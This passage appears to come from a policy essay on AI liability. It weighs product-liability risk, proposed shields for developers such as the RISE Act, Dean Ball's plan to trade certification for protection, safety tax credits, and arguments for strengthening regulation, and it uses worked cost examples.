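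Their second study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found the opposite. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Large suppliers then stopped selling to many implant makers because they earned too little from this business to justify the legal risk, and implant patenting fell sharply.

Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose product to thousands of smaller companies, some of which could not pay for an accident. If it faced unlimited liability for everything its customers did, it might refuse to serve hospitals or start-ups. But AI models are its main business, so it would find leaving the market much harder than DuPont did. It can also monitor how customers use its models, whereas a plastics supplier can do little once the material has left the factory.

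The danger of excessive lawsuits also depends on the kind of harm. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI considers this danger smallest for extreme risks, where the event that makes a company liable is clear and rare, and greatest in fields such as health care, where patients often suffer harm even when everyone has been careful.

### Laws that would shield developers

Liability has one political advantage over regulation, in that it stays in place when a government does nothing. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that liability applies unless a law overrides it. Cutting an inspectorate's budget doesn't affect a victim's right to sue, and a president can't revoke a state's negligence law by executive order.

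But legislators can limit liability, and those who want looser rules often want this too. For example, the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the White House plans to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's misuse. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, which the Senate later removed. Weil opposed the moratorium because it threatened state liability rules. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) observe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm.

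The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish details of how the model works, how they tested it and where it fails. The protection would not cover fraud or recklessness.

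This makes some sense, because a doctor who knows a model's limits is often best placed to catch a mistake. But the doctor can't find a weakness that the developer never tested for. The developer would also lose a financial reason to run more tests than it needed to qualify.

People can oppose special liability for AI and still want developers held responsible. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) argues that general law should govern AI as it governs other conduct, and that special penalties would discourage adoption and favour rich companies over start-ups and nonprofits. This counts against Weil's strict liability, but it gives no more support to a special shield from liability.

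Liability is less useful as a backup if it tends to be weakened at the same time as regulation. Suppose each had a 20% chance of being seriously weakened over a decade. If the two risks were independent, the chance of both being weakened would be 4%. If the same political majority always weakened both together, it would be 20%, and having both would be no safer than having one. Judging by the bills of 2025 and 2026, the two risks seem to be partly linked, though ordinary negligence law has survived so far.

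### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits only if they accept outside supervision. Private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees would check that developers who chose to join met a heightened standard of care. In return, victims could not sue those developers for harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The developers would remain liable for other kinds of harm.

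Ball objects to a single government regulator partly because it would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens. Doctors or lawyers might press it to require that a doctor or lawyer review the AI's work. He also expects Congress to underfund it, as he says Congress has underfunded the agency that enforces chip export controls. Several private bodies could adopt new technology faster, try different methods, and pass safety information between companies that wouldn't trust a regulator with it.

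The plan works only if liability is a real threat to developers. Suppose there is no fine, all the harm in the example comes from misuse, and victims recover 40% of it. A developer without the safeguard then expects to pay $2 million a year in damages, so protection from liability is worth $2 million a year to it. If victims recovered only 10%, protection would be worth $500,000, and no developer would buy a $2 million safeguard to get it. A government that had already weakened liability would therefore have little to offer developers in exchange for adopting the safeguard.

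Competition between certifiers is also risky. A developer would be no better off than before with a certifier that demanded the full safeguard, but would save $1.5 million a year with one that accepted the $500,000 check. The chance of an accident would then be 4% instead of 1%, and victims would have lost their right to sue. Ball's proposal includes protections against such a race to the bottom, but they depend on government oversight of the certifiers. That oversight is a form of regulation, and a later government could loosen it.

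### Rewards for voluntary safety

Governments can also reward precaution instead of penalizing its absence. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government contracts, tax reductions for customers who buy certified systems, and a presidential medal for safety. He thinks these measures are realistic while Congress resists mandates, because they impose no duties.

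A credit could work well alongside liability. If the government refunded 25% of the $2 million safeguard, the developer would pay $1.5 million, less than the $1.6 million it would save in damages, so it would install the safeguard even if nobody enforced the rule. The government would spend $500,000 a year to prevent $4 million of expected harm. But it would also pay developers that would have bought the safeguard anyway, and it would need auditors to catch companies that relabel ordinary product development as safety research.

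Arbel also points to the low injury rates in OSHA's voluntary programmes, but a low rate is a condition of membership. More usefully, he suggests that precautions which start as voluntary can become the standard of reasonable care. If tax credits led most developers to adopt a new test, a court could ask why a developer being sued had not used it. Voluntary measures could then raise the legal standard, just as industry-wide neglect would lower it.

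### The case for repairing regulation

Weil summarizes and disputes an argument by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that liability is useful mainly for filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. The three doubt that liability can deal with very large harms or that courts will adapt fast enough. They also worry that some developers will irrationally press ahead, whatever damages they might face.

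The case for regulation is strongest for disasters that nobody could reverse. A court can order compensation after a pandemic, but only a rule backed by a regulator is likely to stop the release of a model that would help cause one. Most of the alternatives would also need new legislation. Compulsory insurance and certification with legal protection both need a new law and a public authority to supervise them. Courts could extend strict liability to AI by themselves, but Weil accepts that this may be too slow and would prefer legislation. A legislature willing to pass such laws could also give the existing regulator more staff. In the first example, restoring the chance of detection from 10% to 20% would make the safeguard worth buying even if nobody sued.

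Weil argues that nobody knows which rules would make frontier models safe, so even a well-funded regulator might enforce the wrong ones. Liability rewards a developer for any precaution that works, including those no official has thought of. This is a good reason to keep liability even under a strong regulator. But it does little to justify having no regulator, because a regulator can impose some useful duties, such as reporting incidents or protecting model weights from theft, without knowing how to make a model safe.

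The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability a supporting role, and Weil would keep some direct regulation. He accepts that developers may be unable to defend themselves against hackers working for a state, so the government may have to set security rules and help developers meet them. He also thinks that releasing model weights may need its own rules. If one company's open model helped foreign rivals catch up, and another company then cut its testing to stay ahead and caused an accident, no court would hold the first company liable.
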